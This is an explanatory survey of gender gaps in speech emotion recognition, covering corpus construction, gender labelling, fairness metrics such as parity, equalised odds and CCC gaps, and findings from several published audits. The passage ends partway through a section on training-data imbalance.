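# Gender bias in speech emotion recognition and its documented sources

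## How speech emotion recognition works and where gender can enter

Speech emotion recognition (SER) systems predict, from a few seconds of recorded speech, which emotion a speaker expresses or which emotion listeners hear in the voice. They return either the name of an emotion, such as anger or sadness, or a position on a scale, such as how energetic the speaker sounds. Many score better for one gender than for the other. This difference is called the gender gap and is usually the score for female speakers minus the score for male speakers. It often favours women for one emotion and men for another.

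Such a gap is much easier to find than to explain. Before a system makes its first prediction, people choose the recordings, listen to them, name the emotions they hear and combine their answers into a form a computer can learn from. Gender can affect each of these steps, as following a single clip shows.

### From a podcast to a predicted emotion

MSP-Podcast is a collection of English podcast speech and, according to *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026), probably the largest speech emotion dataset. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues built it over ten years, as they describe in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025). They searched audio-sharing sites for English podcasts with clean sound, a permissive licence and topics likely to stir emotion. Software cut the 6,007 podcasts they chose into speaking turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, long enough for a listener to judge the emotion and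 short enough that it should not change partway through. The software also discarded turns with music, heavy noise or a second speaker.

Millions of turns remained, most of them presumably neutral. To find the emotional ones, the team ran existing SER models on all of them and picked turns that ranked high for the target emotion. Another model predicted each speaker's gender from the audio, and the team kept separate lists for women and men so that both would be well represented.

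So SER models helped select the corpus's clips before any rater heard them. If those models tended to miss quiet anger in women's voices, for example, raters would hear fewer such clips, and later models would have fewer to train on. Busso and colleagues worried about this kind of influence in general, though not about gender in particular. They used more than 48 selection criteria from different models to reduce it, and they built one test set from 117 podcasts without selecting clips by emotion. Neutral speech makes up about 46% of that set.

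At least five raters then listen to the clip. Each picks one main emotion from a list of eight (anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral) or types in another. Each also rates the clip from 1 to 7 on three scales. Their combined answers become the label, the answer the system should learn to give.

The system needs sound represented as numbers. Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues (2019), in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*, used the older method of designing acoustic features by hand. They cut the audio into overlapping 40-millisecond windows and measured the energy of each window in 40 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. They compressed these measurements to 24 numbers per window, known as mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). About 4.5 seconds of speech gave a grid of 24 by 279 numbers, from which a neural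 network estimated how energetic the speaker sounded.

Newer systems mostly start from a pretrained speech model instead, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM. These large networks have already learned from unlabelled speech, for instance by filling in hidden stretches of a recording from the rest. Researchers often leave the pretrained model unchanged and train only a small classifier on the numbers it produces. *EMO-SUPERB* (Wu, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 such models with plain frequency-band energies on six corpora. The best model averaged 0.38, where 1 would be perfect, while the plain energies averaged 0.19.

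The classifier gives each emotion a probability and predicts the most probable one or, in systems that allow several emotions at once, every emotion whose probability is above a threshold. Researchers compare the predictions with the labels over thousands of clips. To look for a gender gap, they make this comparison separately for women and men.

Speech emotion recognition has a high error rate for everybody, and any gender gap comes on top of that. The best baseline of Busso and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.36 on a test set with equal numbers of all eight emotions, and 0.30 on their main test set. (Macro-F1 is the average, across emotions, of a score that is lowered by both missed emotions and false alarms.)

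### What counts as the right answer

The emotion labels in MSP-Podcast come from raters who listened to the clips, not from asking the speakers what they felt. If a system classifies a woman's clip as angry and the raters labeled it neutral, the evaluation counts this as an error, even though the raters may have misjudged her emotion.

Acted recordings can be labelled with the emotion the actor was supposed to perform instead of the emotion raters perceived, and the two often differ. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that listeners recognised the intended emotion from sound alone 40.9% of the time in CREMA-D, a corpus of short acted sentences. CREMA-D also has more than one set of rater labels, because some raters heard the voice, some saw the face and some had both. Wu and colleagues note that many earlier studies trained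 voice-only systems on labels from raters who had also seen the face, or did not say which labels they had used.

Some labels are emotion categories, such as anger or fear. Others place the clip on scales: activation, also called arousal, runs from calm to active, valence from negative to positive, and dominance from weak to strong. The label on each scale is the average of the raters' scores. Categories are easier to interpret, but they group together speech that sounds quite different, such as cold anger and shouting. Scales preserve that difference but don't name the emotion. Researchers usually evaluate predictions on scales with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures agreement between predicted and rated values and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. On the main MSP-Podcast test set, the WavLM baseline of Busso and colleagues reached a CCC of 0.72 for valence and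 activation and 0.65 for dominance.

When emotions are labelled as categories, researchers also have to choose how to combine the raters' answers. In an example from Wu and colleagues, ten people rate a clip, with six choosing happiness and one each choosing disgust, contempt, fear and neutral. A voted label records only happiness, while a soft label records the share of raters who chose each category, which is 0.6 for happiness and 0.1 for each of the others. Voting gives no label when no emotion wins, which happened for 48,180 of the 267,905 clips in MSP-Podcast, or 18%.

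Soft labels still need a cut-off, since most evaluation scores require a yes or no for each emotion. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) counts an emotion as present if its share of the votes exceeds one divided by the number of emotions. With eight emotions the cut-off is 0.125, so one vote out of five is enough but one out of ten is not. The study also uses only clips on which more than half of the raters agreed.

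### The recordings

Researchers train and test SER systems on acted and naturalistic corpora. In acted corpora, performers speak in a required emotion or improvise a scene meant to provoke one. Naturalistic corpora use real-life speech, such as podcasts. With actors, researchers can have every speaker say the same sentence in every emotion and can hire as many women as men. But acted emotion tends to be exaggerated or stereotyped, as Busso and colleagues point out. This matters for gender because an actor who has to sound angry may fall back on how an angry woman or an angry man is supposed to sound. Naturalistic speech avoids that problem, but some emotions are much rarer in it than others. MSP-Podcast, for example, has 79,117 neutral clips and only 1,943 for fear.

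Eight corpora turn up again and again in work on the gender gap.

| Corpus | Language | Kind of speech | Size | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | English | acted, scripted and improvised | 10,039 clips, 12.4 hours | 5 | 5 |
| MSP-IMPROV | English | acted, scripted and improvised | 8,438 clips, 9.5 hours | 6 | 6 |
| CREMA-D | English | acted, fixed sentences | 7,442 clips, 5.3 hours | 43 | 48 |
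| RAVDESS | English | acted, fixed sentences | 1,440 spoken clips | 12 | 12 |
| EmoDB | German | acted | 535 clips | 5 | 5 |
| NNIME | Mandarin | acted, improvised | 5,596 clips | 24 | 19 |
| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | English | podcasts | 267,905 clips, 409 hours | probably 1,598 | probably 2,043 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Mandarin | podcasts | 70,000 clips, 147 hours | unknown | unknown |

Each dialogue in IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV is between one woman and one man. The IEMOCAP scenes are mostly about lovers, and, unusually, the actors in that corpus also rated themselves. Each corpus has only five or six speakers of each gender, so one odd voice can shift the average for all the women or all the men. A gender gap found in these corpora may therefore reflect particular actors more than gender.

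CREMA-D is safer in this respect. Its 91 actors spoke twelve set sentences in six emotions, and 2,443 people rated the recordings. The RAVDESS recordings by Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, number 7,356 because they include singing and video. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* lists just two spoken sentences, one about kids and one about dogs by a door, in eight emotional tones. EmoDB, the Berlin database, is smaller. *Implementing machine learning techniques for continuous emotion prediction* reports 535 recordings, which ten actors made under the guidance of phoneticians. In NNIME, pairs of actors improvise scenes at home. Wu and colleagues give its length as 3.3 hours, but Busso and colleagues give it as 11.

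BIIC-Podcast is the Taiwanese counterpart of MSP-Podcast. Its makers followed the same procedure, so the two are convenient for comparing languages. The numbers of female and male speakers are unknown, but its clips have gender labels, and *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) uses roughly equal numbers of female and male clips.

The MSP-Podcast speaker counts in the table are uncertain because Busso and colleagues report more women than men in their text but more men than women in their table. Their table is more likely to be right, since Wu and colleagues counted 904 women and 1,268 men in an earlier release. The dataset has had many releases, and version 1.3, which Gorrostieta and colleagues used, had 33,439 clips, an eighth of the final number. Two studies of "MSP-Podcast" may therefore rest on quite different data.

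### How a speaker comes to count as female or male

To compute a gender gap, researchers need to know each speaker's gender, which is nearly always labeled as either male or female. This is easy to record in an acted corpus, where the researchers recruited the speakers, but harder to establish for podcasts. Gorrostieta and colleagues report that the gender labels for version 1.3 of MSP-Podcast came from looking up speakers whose names appeared in the podcast or its description. This provided labels for 28,266 clips and left 5,173 with no speaker identity or gender. For the final version, annotators used each podcast's web page to identify the participants, then matched every clip to a speaker by ear, marking the hard cases as unknown.

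Gender labels can also come from a model. *NaturalVoices* (2025), a dataset built from the same podcasts for research on changing one voice into another, uses a pretrained model to label gender from the audio of each segment. This takes little effort, but such a model can only sort people by how they sound. It may label a woman with a low voice as male, so a gap calculated from these labels would be between female-sounding and male-sounding voices, which is slightly different from a gap between women and men.

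Researchers usually exclude clips without a gender label from the analysis. Lin and colleagues, for instance, removed them from the test set in *EMO-Debias*. Speakers who are hard to identify are unlikely to be a random sample, because hosts and well-known guests are much easier to look up than callers.

The larger omission is of people whom the labels "male" and "female" do not adequately describe. A corpus with only these labels has no correct one for a non-binary speaker. A transgender speaker's label may be correct, outdated because it came from an old web page, or inferred from pitch by a model, and nothing in the data shows which. As a result, nobody can calculate how well a system works for either group. Gorrostieta and colleagues concede that treating gender as binary is "not entirely valid" but do so because their data offer no alternative. Recordings with more detailed information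 about gender are beginning to appear. *Queer Waves* (Siegert, Marquenie and Grawunder, 2025) presents a corpus of German podcast and YouTube speech from people who describe themselves as LGBTQIA+, with particular attention to gender identity. The corpus was not designed to study emotion, however, so it cannot yet fill this gap in SER research.

### Where a gap could do harm

One use of speech emotion recognition is in call centres. Gorrostieta and colleagues, who worked at the company Cogito, reduced their recordings to telephone quality because they wanted to process call-centre audio. Telephone transmission may add to a gender gap. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the codecs that compress speech for transmission degrade women's voices more than men's.

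Speech emotion recognition (SER) is also studied in mental health, and there is enough work to support a systematic review, *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health*. Concern about gender bias in this area is often about men. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues argue that SER systems tend to favour female speakers and that misreading a man's emotions could delay help he urgently needs.

*How Should Voice Assistants Deal With Users' Emotions?* (Ma, Drewes and Butz, 2022) describes a small experiment in which 22 women and 24 men were asked to cheer up an angry, sad or frightened cartoon figure by talking to it. Vokaturi, a ready-made emotion detector, reported different emotions for the women's and men's replies. It had been trained on nine men and five women, drawn from EmoDB and a second corpus with four male speakers. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the difference was larger than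 chance, and they could not tell whether the women had really answered differently or the detector had treated their voices differently. A voice assistant that adjusted its tone to such readings could not tell these explanations apart either.

These harms are predicted but have not been documented. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Emo-bias* that a system less accurate for one gender could deny that group equal access to services, but neither they nor the others follow actual callers, patients or users to see how wrong predictions affected them. The concrete cases in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* come mostly from speech recognition, the conversion of speech to text, which makes more errors for speakers of African American English and for second-language speakers in automatically scored job interviews. These cases make it plausible that unequal emotion recognition would hurt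 people too, but they are evidence about a different technology.

### Where a gap can enter

There are six points at which a system can come to treat women's and men's voices differently:

1. The training recordings may contain more speech from one gender, or more anger from men and more sadness from women.
2. Women's and men's voices differ physically, and acoustic features may capture one kind of voice better than the other.
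3. Raters may hear the same emotion differently depending on their own gender or the speaker's.
4. Voting, averaging and cut-offs discard some of the raters' answers, possibly more of them for one gender.
5. A pretrained model may bring in associations from its unlabelled speech, and training for the best overall score may sacrifice the smaller group.
6. A system that treats both genders alike on one corpus may stop doing so on another corpus or in another language, and speech language models, which answer questions about a recording in words, may have gaps of their own.

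## How a gender gap is measured and what large audits have found

Researchers have to measure a gender gap before they can trace it to any of these six points. They can use several formulas, and the same predictions can show a large gap under one and none under another. Audits, which compare scores for women and men across many systems, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each formula measures.

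### The gap for one emotion

Imagine a test set with 100 clips from women and 100 from men. Raters heard sadness in 40 of the women's clips and 20 of the men's. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of these sad clips that the system classifies as sad. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all the other clips that it wrongly classifies as sad. Each rate has its own gender gap:

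TPR gap = TPR(women) − TPR(men)

FPR gap = FPR(women) − FPR(men)

When both gaps are zero, the system satisfies equalised odds for sadness. Statistical parity, or demographic parity, leaves the labels out. It requires only that the system predict sadness equally often for both genders:

parity gap = (share of women's clips predicted sad) − (share of men's clips predicted sad)

A perfect classifier finds all 40 sad clips from women and all 20 from men, with no false alarms. Its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 for both genders, so it has no odds gap. But it predicts sadness for 40% of the women's clips and 20% of the men's, which is a parity gap of 0.20. To reach parity at 30 clips each, it would have to miss ten sad clips from women and classify as sad ten clips from men that the raters labeled as something else. The TPR for women would fall to 0.75, and the FPR for men would rise to 0.125. Whenever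 one gender has a larger share of sad labels, a classifier that matches the labels perfectly fails parity.

The choice between equalised odds and parity depends on how far one trusts the labels. If raters tend to hear sadness in women's voices that isn't there, a system that copies them satisfies equalised odds and repeats their mistake. A parity test would reveal the mistake, but it would also penalise an accurate system if the women in the corpus really were sadder. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) uses parity on the grounds that nobody knows the true distribution of emotions by gender. Parity is reasonable in that study because it gives text models image captions that differ only in the person's gender, so a fair model should respond to them alike, whereas women and men talking on podcasts are not matched in this way.

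Many studies of speech use the F1 score instead. It combines the TPR with precision, the share of the system's "sad" predictions that agree with the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

F1 gap = F1(women) − F1(men)

F1 can differ between women and men even when equalised odds hold. Suppose that, in the same 200 clips, the system finds 80% of the sad clips and misclassifies 10% of the others as sad, for women and men alike. Among the women, it gets 32 sad clips right and raises 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. Among the men, it gets 16 right and raises 8 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.73. The gap of 0.09 arises only because sadness is more common in the women's clips.

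Precision on its own has the same drawback. In *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) adapt equalised odds to several emotions by comparing recall and precision for each. Where the labels differ a lot between groups, they first balance the test set by taking 1,000 clips from the smallest group and 1,000 with similar labels from each of the other groups. Few other studies in this field take this precaution.

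### The gap on a scale

Activation, valence and dominance have no hits and misses to count. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, note that there is no settled definition of fairness for predictions on a scale. They use the difference in the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC gap = CCC(women) − CCC(men)

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

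Here x stands for the predictions and y for the ratings. The covariance, cov, measures how much the two rise and fall together, and the variance, var, measures how spread out each one is.

The last term in the formula penalises a system that is off by a constant amount. For example, if predictions and ratings of women's activation both run from 0 to 1, each with a variance of 0.02, and match perfectly, the CCC for women is 1. If the system instead rates every woman 0.1 too high, the CCC drops to 0.80, although the system still ranks their clips in the right order.

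A CCC gap can also come from the labels alone. If a system adds random errors with a variance of 0.01 to ratings with a variance of 0.02, its CCC is 0.80. If the ratings have a variance of only 0.01 and the errors stay the same size, the CCC falls to 0.67. A system would therefore score worse on whichever gender's emotion ratings vary less in the test set, even if its errors were no larger.

Derington and colleagues supplement the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) by dividing each scale into four equal bins and computing recall and precision for each. This can show where a gap occurs, for instance in the most energetic quarter of the activation scale. For recordings without labels, they use parity instead, comparing how many predictions fall in each bin for each gender.

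### From single emotions to a whole system

A system that recognises eight emotions has eight F1 gaps, and researchers usually want one number. The obvious choice is the gap in macro-F1. But in an average over emotions, gaps of opposite sign cancel out. Take a system with two emotions:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, happiness | 0.70 | 0.42 | +0.28 |
| F1, neutral | 0.40 | 0.66 | −0.26 |
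| Macro-F1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | +0.01 |

This system's macro-F1 gap is only 0.01, even though its performance differs widely between the groups within individual classes. *Fair Enough* (2023), on fairness research in language processing, proposes comparing the groups within each class before combining the classes. Lin and colleagues do this in two ways. *Emo-bias* averages the absolute gaps, while *EMO-Debias* takes their root mean square. Both methods give 0.27 here, but the root mean square gives more weight to large gaps. For example, four gaps of 0.10 have the same average as one gap of 0.40 and three of zero, but the root mean square is 0.10 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

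*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) scores a system by its worst gap and also compares which wrong labels each group receives. A speech system might miss anger equally often in both genders, and so have equal recall, but mistake women's anger for sadness and men's for neutral speech. A call centre using it would then treat the two callers differently. Most audits turn several classes into a series of yes-or-no questions, but fairness checks done this way proved unreliable in the study's tests, which used adult and student data rather than speech.

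Even two formulas with the same name can give different results. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) defines the parity gap as the difference between the two groups, which is 0.20 for the perfect classifier above. The formula in *EMO-Debias* compares each gender with the average for everyone, which gives a difference of 0.10 for the same classifier (0.40 against 0.30). It then adds up the squares of these differences over all emotions without dividing by the number of emotions, so the total tends to grow as more emotions are included. Lin and colleagues put standardised reporting first among the open problems in their 2026 survey of fairness in speech technology.

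### Weak models and small groups of speakers

A system that labels every clip "neutral" is useless, but it has no gender gap in true positive rates, false positive rates or parity. Real systems behave almost this way on emotions they can hardly recognise. In *Emo-bias*, for example, the average F1 gap for disgust on BIIC-Podcast is 0.0, probably because the systems recognised almost no disgust in anyone.

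A small gender gap means little without the model's overall score. Derington and colleagues tested eleven models, and axlstm, a small network pretrained on general audio, passed the most fairness tests, at 98%. It also tied for last in accuracy, with an average score of 0.38, while WavLM scored 0.58 and passed 93% of the fairness tests. On valence, axlstm passed every fairness test with a CCC of only 0.14. These percentages cover accent, language, wording and pitch as well as gender, and the link between low accuracy and passing fairness tests is loose, since an equally inaccurate model passed 95%.

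Chance alone can also produce a gap between groups. To find out how large this gap can be, Derington and colleagues simulated models that guess at random. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and took the largest difference between groups as the limit for passing. For gender, the limits are 0.075 for the CCC and 0.175 for the recall of a single emotion. The recall limit is so high because a rare emotion may have only about 50 clips among 1,000. The tests compare each gender with the whole test set, so if women and men had equally many clips of an emotion, their recall could differ by almost 0.35 and the model would still pass. Derington and colleagues warn that passing does not prove that a model is fair, though failing suggests that it is unfair.

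Their simulations draw every clip independently, but real clips come in batches from the same speaker. Suppose a system scores 0.65 on nine of IEMOCAP's ten actors and 0.40 on the tenth, a woman with an unusual voice. The average is then 0.60 for the five women and 0.65 for the five men, and the apparent gender gap of −0.05 is due to one person. More clips from the same ten actors would only make the estimate of her score more precise. With 30 speakers of each gender, the same voice would shift the women's average by less than 0.01.

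Wagner and colleagues computed a separate concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for each of the 19 speakers in their MSP-Podcast test set who had more than 200 clips. For activation and dominance, the models performed about equally well on most of these speakers, but every model performed poorly on two of them. The models' rankings of speakers by CCC were also mostly similar for activation, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.96, but for valence the correlations fell as low as 0.33. They concluded that their pretrained models were fair to the two genders but not to individual speakers.

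### Ninety-six systems on six corpora

*Emo-bias* is the largest audit so far. Lin and colleagues compared 15 pretrained speech models and a baseline that uses plain frequency-band energies (a "filterbank"). They trained each of these 16 on each of six corpora, making 96 systems. All the systems have the same small classifier on top, so any difference between them should come from the pretrained model or the corpus. Each system can predict several emotions for one clip, and Lin and colleagues measure gender gaps in F1.

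On average, macro-F1 was slightly higher for women. The gaps for individual emotions look quite different. The table gives their approximate averages for the models that did best overall, in points of 0.01 F1.

| Corpus | Happiness | Neutral | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast | +29 | −25 | +2 |
| CREMA-D | +9 | −3 | +3 |
| IEMOCAP | +7 | −5 | +2 |
| MSP-IMPROV | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| MSP-Podcast | +2 | −3 | 0 |

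The results for BIIC-Podcast, the Mandarin podcast corpus, closely resemble the invented example with two emotions. From the last column alone, it would seem as fair as IEMOCAP. The differences are even harder to see in MSP-Podcast, where the macro-F1 gap is close to zero even though the systems are about 8 to 10 points better at recognising anger in women and up to 12 points better at recognising contempt in men. On the sixth corpus, the acted Mandarin NNIME, the gap for happiness varies between models, and the gaps for neutral speech are small.

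The choice of pretrained model made much less difference to the gender gap than the choice of corpus. Across the 16 feature types, the average absolute gap ranged from 7.6 to 11.3 points on BIIC-Podcast and from 2.7 to 4.2 on IEMOCAP. Among the pretrained models, the average over all six corpora ranged from 4.9 to 6.3 points, with Modified CPC the highest. Every system trained on BIIC-Podcast had its largest gap in women's favour on happiness and its largest in men's favour on neutral speech.

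The filterbank had by far the smallest average gap, at 2.7 points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to poor recognition rather than fairness, because systems built on filterbank features find so few of the emotional clips that there is little room for a difference. Even so, the filterbank had a gap of 7.6 points on BIIC-Podcast.

Lin and colleagues also asked whether the systems do better on pleasant emotions in women and unpleasant ones in men. They add up the F1 gaps for the positive emotions and subtract those for the negative ones:

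valence gap = (sum of gaps for positive emotions) − (sum of gaps for negative emotions)

Surprise can be positive or negative, so the calculation splits its clips by valence and weights the two parts by their share. A positive valence gap means that the systems favour women on positive emotions compared with negative ones. On the two Mandarin corpora, the gap was positive and often large. On BIIC-Podcast, it was 10.7 points with WavLM, 36.0 with the filterbank and 44.2 with the NPC model. On the English corpora, it was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

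Lin and colleagues interpret this as showing that systems trained on Mandarin associate women's speech with positive emotion and men's with negative emotion. The BIIC-Podcast result supports a narrower claim. Happiness is the only purely positive emotion on its list, so the 29-point gap for happiness accounts for much of the total. The models also did not score higher on men for every negative emotion. For sadness, the best models scored 2 to 13 points higher on women. There are also only two Mandarin corpora, one of them acted, so the pattern could reflect how the recordings were made as easily as anything about the language.

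F1 also depends on how common an emotion is. *EMO-Debias* lists the clips in one CREMA-D test set on which more than half of the raters agreed. Sadness accounts for 35 of the 531 clips from women and 7 of the 368 from men. Happiness is also more common among the women's clips, while neutral speech makes up 50% of the women's clips and 68% of the men's. A system with identical true and false positive rates for both genders would therefore get a higher F1 for women on sadness and happiness and a higher F1 for men on neutral speech. *Emo-bias* reports gaps in the same directions for CREMA-D. Disgust is an exception, because the systems score lower on it for women even though it is more common among the women's clips. So some of the gaps in *Emo-bias* may result from how common each emotion is and others from real differences in recognition, and F1 alone is not enough to distinguish them.

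### Gaps on scales and in other languages

Wagner and colleagues tested seven pretrained variants of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, along with an older kind of network without pretraining. They trained every model on MSP-Podcast to predict activation, dominance and valence. They then tested the models on 12,902 podcast clips from 30 women and 30 men, the whole IEMOCAP dataset, and 685 clips from YouTube film reviews, rated for how positive the reviewer was.

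The gaps were small. For activation and dominance, nearly all models did slightly worse for women on MSP-Podcast, and nearly all did slightly better for women on IEMOCAP. For valence, most models did better for women on both corpora, except the network without pretraining. Averaged over all corpora and scales, the pretrained models had gaps of 0.007 to 0.029 in women's favour, while the network without pretraining had a gap of 0.043 in men's favour.

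Those averages keep the sign of each gap, so a deficit for women on podcasts and an advantage on IEMOCAP partly cancel, making the models look somewhat fairer than they are. But the separate gaps for activation and dominance are also mostly small, and the podcast test has 60 speakers, so individual voices affect its results less than in most tests. The gaps are much smaller than the one Gorrostieta and colleagues found in 2019 on an earlier release of the podcast corpus, where the CCC for activation was 0.234 lower for women.

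For *EMOVOME* (2024), Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues collected 999 real WhatsApp voice messages from 50 women and 50 men in Spain. They compared the gender gaps on this corpus with those on two English corpora, and gathered earlier results for Spanish or partly Spanish corpora. The table lists the gaps in accuracy for emotion categories. Its speaker numbers cover the whole corpus for the first three corpora and only the test set for the others.

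| Corpus | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish part of INTERFACE | 1 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Mexican Emotional Speech Database | 4 | 4 | −4.4 |
| EmoFilm | 24 | 33 | −5.9 |
| EMOVOME | 10 | 10 | −1.7 |
| IEMOCAP | 1 | 1 | −5.9 |
| RAVDESS | 5 in total | | +29.7 |

The largest gap in the table, almost 30 points in women's favour on RAVDESS, is one of the least informative because it comes from five actors speaking two fixed sentences. The IEMOCAP figure compares one woman with one man. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues say that nobody should draw conclusions from these two results. EmoFilm has more speakers, taken from film clips, and its results suggest better recognition of men.

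On their own voice messages, the gap depended on who supplied the labels. With labels from clinical psychologists, the systems were about 10 points more accurate for men on both valence and activation. With labels from three people without such training, men were 4.6 points ahead on valence and women 1.9 points ahead on activation. Combining the two sets of labels shrank the gaps to 0.3 and 1.4 points. The recordings and test speakers were the same each time, but the model could differ because the researchers picked the best-performing one for each set of labels. The test group of 20 people is too small to show that psychologists' labels disadvantage women, but the results do show that a 10-point gap can easily disappear.

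### Separating gender from age and race

Comparing results for women and men does not account for other differences between the two groups. If the women in a corpus happen to be older, and the system is less accurate on older voices, the effect of age looks like a gender gap. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, try to avoid this with a method they call Weighted Attribute Fairness, which models the system's errors using several attributes at once.

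The method first calculates an error for each clip and each emotion. If p is the probability the system gives an emotion, the error is −log(p) when the clip has that label and −log(1 − p) when it does not. Confident mistakes therefore produce much larger errors than uncertain ones. A second, much smaller model then learns to predict these errors from the speaker's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, together with 100 numbers taken from the emotion system's internal representation of the clip. The fairness score is the weight this model gives to sex. A score of zero means that sex makes no difference, and a positive score means more error for men, because men are coded as 1 and women as −1.

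Ogunnubi and colleagues trained HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D, then applied the method to both. The last column of the table below adds the approximate F1 gaps from *Emo-bias* on the same corpus. A positive number in any column means the systems do better for women.

| Emotion | HuBERT, score for sex | WavLM, score for sex | F1 gap in *Emo-bias* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 | +1 |
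| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 | −4 |
| Fear | +0.055 | +0.071 | +3 |
| Happiness | +0.140 | +0.180 | +9 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 | −3 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 | +8 |

Women have the larger error on four of the six emotions, but the largest differences are for happiness, where men have the larger error. The scores for race, ethnicity and age never exceed 0.08 in absolute value, so the sex difference for happiness stands out. Both methods give the same direction for disgust, fear, happiness and neutral speech, which is some evidence that the gap for happiness is not just a product of the F1 formula.

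Ogunnubi and colleagues and *Emo-bias* disagree clearly about sadness, and the reason may be that they use different labels. Ogunnubi and colleagues describe CREMA-D's six emotions as balanced, which fits labels based on the emotions the actors were asked to perform. *Emo-bias* uses the labels given by raters, who heard much more sadness in women. A system could be worse at recognising intended sadness in women than in men and still get a higher F1 for women on perceived sadness.

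The method has weaknesses. Ogunnubi and colleagues split the clips at random within each emotion, so the same actors probably appear in both training and testing, and the systems may have learned individual voices. The 100 numbers from the internal representation may also carry information about gender, in which case part of the gender effect would appear in their weights instead of in the score for sex. The paper also describes the second model once as linear and once as a network with a hidden layer. A weight can be read directly as an effect in a linear model, but this is not straightforward when there is a hidden layer.

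To validate their scores, Ogunnubi and colleagues built artificial predictions with known biases and measured how much information each attribute gave about the errors. The correlation with this reference was 0.82 for their scores, −0.79 for the false positive rate, −0.63 for statistical parity and 0.59 for the true positive rate. The false positive rate did as well as their scores when only the ranking counted. The method therefore has a real advantage over statistical parity but hardly any over the false positive rate, which is much simpler to compute. Its main attraction is that it considers age and race at the same time.

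### Is one gender consistently worse off?

Speech emotion recognition does not consistently favour women or men across corpora. Men do slightly worse on average in *Emo-bias*, while women do worse on EmoFilm and, with the psychologists' labels, on the Spanish voice messages. On the activation scale, the gap reverses between MSP-Podcast and IEMOCAP even with the same model. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) finds that the gap in newer speech language models depends on both the model and the language.

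The gaps for single emotions are more regular. In five of the six corpora in *Emo-bias*, the systems tended to recognise happiness better in women and neutral speech better in men, and the error scores of Ogunnubi and colleagues show the same pattern on CREMA-D. Outside BIIC-Podcast, the differences are mostly below 10 points. Lin and colleagues found that such gaps are associated with differences in how often each emotion occurs among the women and men in the training recordings.

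## Training recordings that differ by gender in number and in emotion

A training set can be unbalanced by gender in two ways. It may contain fewer clips from one gender, or the women's clips may contain a different mix of emotions from the men's, for instance more sadness and less anger. Many corpora have some of both imbalances, but the two should affect a model differently.

### What each imbalance does to a model

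Training adjusts a model to minimize its average error over all clips. If women supply 18% of the clips, their voices carry only 18% of the weight in that average, so the model can have a low overall error but a high error on women's voices. It also has fewer examples from which to learn how women's voices vary. Such a model would probably miss emotions and report absent ones more often for women than for men.

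A difference in emotion mix makes gender itself a clue. When a model has to choose between sadness and neutral speech, the odds it should learn are the product of two ratios:

P(sad | x, g) / P(neutral | x, g) = [p(x | sad, g) / p(x | neutral, g)] × [P(sad | g) / P(neutral | g)]

x is the sound of the clip and g is the speaker's gender, which a model can usually detect from the voice. The first ratio on the right measures how much better the sound fits sadness than neutral speech. The second is the number of sad clips per neutral clip from speakers of that gender in the training set.

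Suppose a clip sounds three times as typical of sadness as of neutral speech, whether the speaker is a woman or a man. If the training set has one sad clip for every two neutral ones among women, the odds of sadness for a woman are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the model labels the clip "sad". If it has one sad clip for every six neutral ones among men, the odds for a man are 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, and the model labels the clip "neutral". Over many clips, the model will detect a larger share of the sad clips from women than from men, but it will also mislabel a larger share of women's neutral clips as sad.

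Audio classifiers do pick up clues of this sort. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes models trained to recognise everyday sounds from recordings with a second, irrelevant sound in the background. Models trained on car sounds with male speech, or liquid sounds with female speech, recognised significantly fewer of those sounds when the speech was removed. A model trained on dog sounds with a clock in the background did not depend on the clock. This is only an analogy, since the models could rely on the presence of a voice without distinguishing the speaker's gender.

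### Too few women

Gorrostieta and colleagues ran one of the earliest audits of the gender gap on a training set with very few women. In version 1.3 of MSP-Podcast, women spoke 38% of the clips with a known gender, but Gorrostieta and colleagues report very different shares for the three parts of the corpus:

| Part | Clips | Share from women |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,132 | 18% |
| Validation | 4,098 | 47% |
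| Test | 9,036 | 67% |

The model therefore learned from about 2,700 clips of women and 12,400 of men. If each part of the corpus had received the same share of women's clips, the training set would have had about 5,750 of them. More than half of the shortage of women's clips came from the way the corpus was divided.

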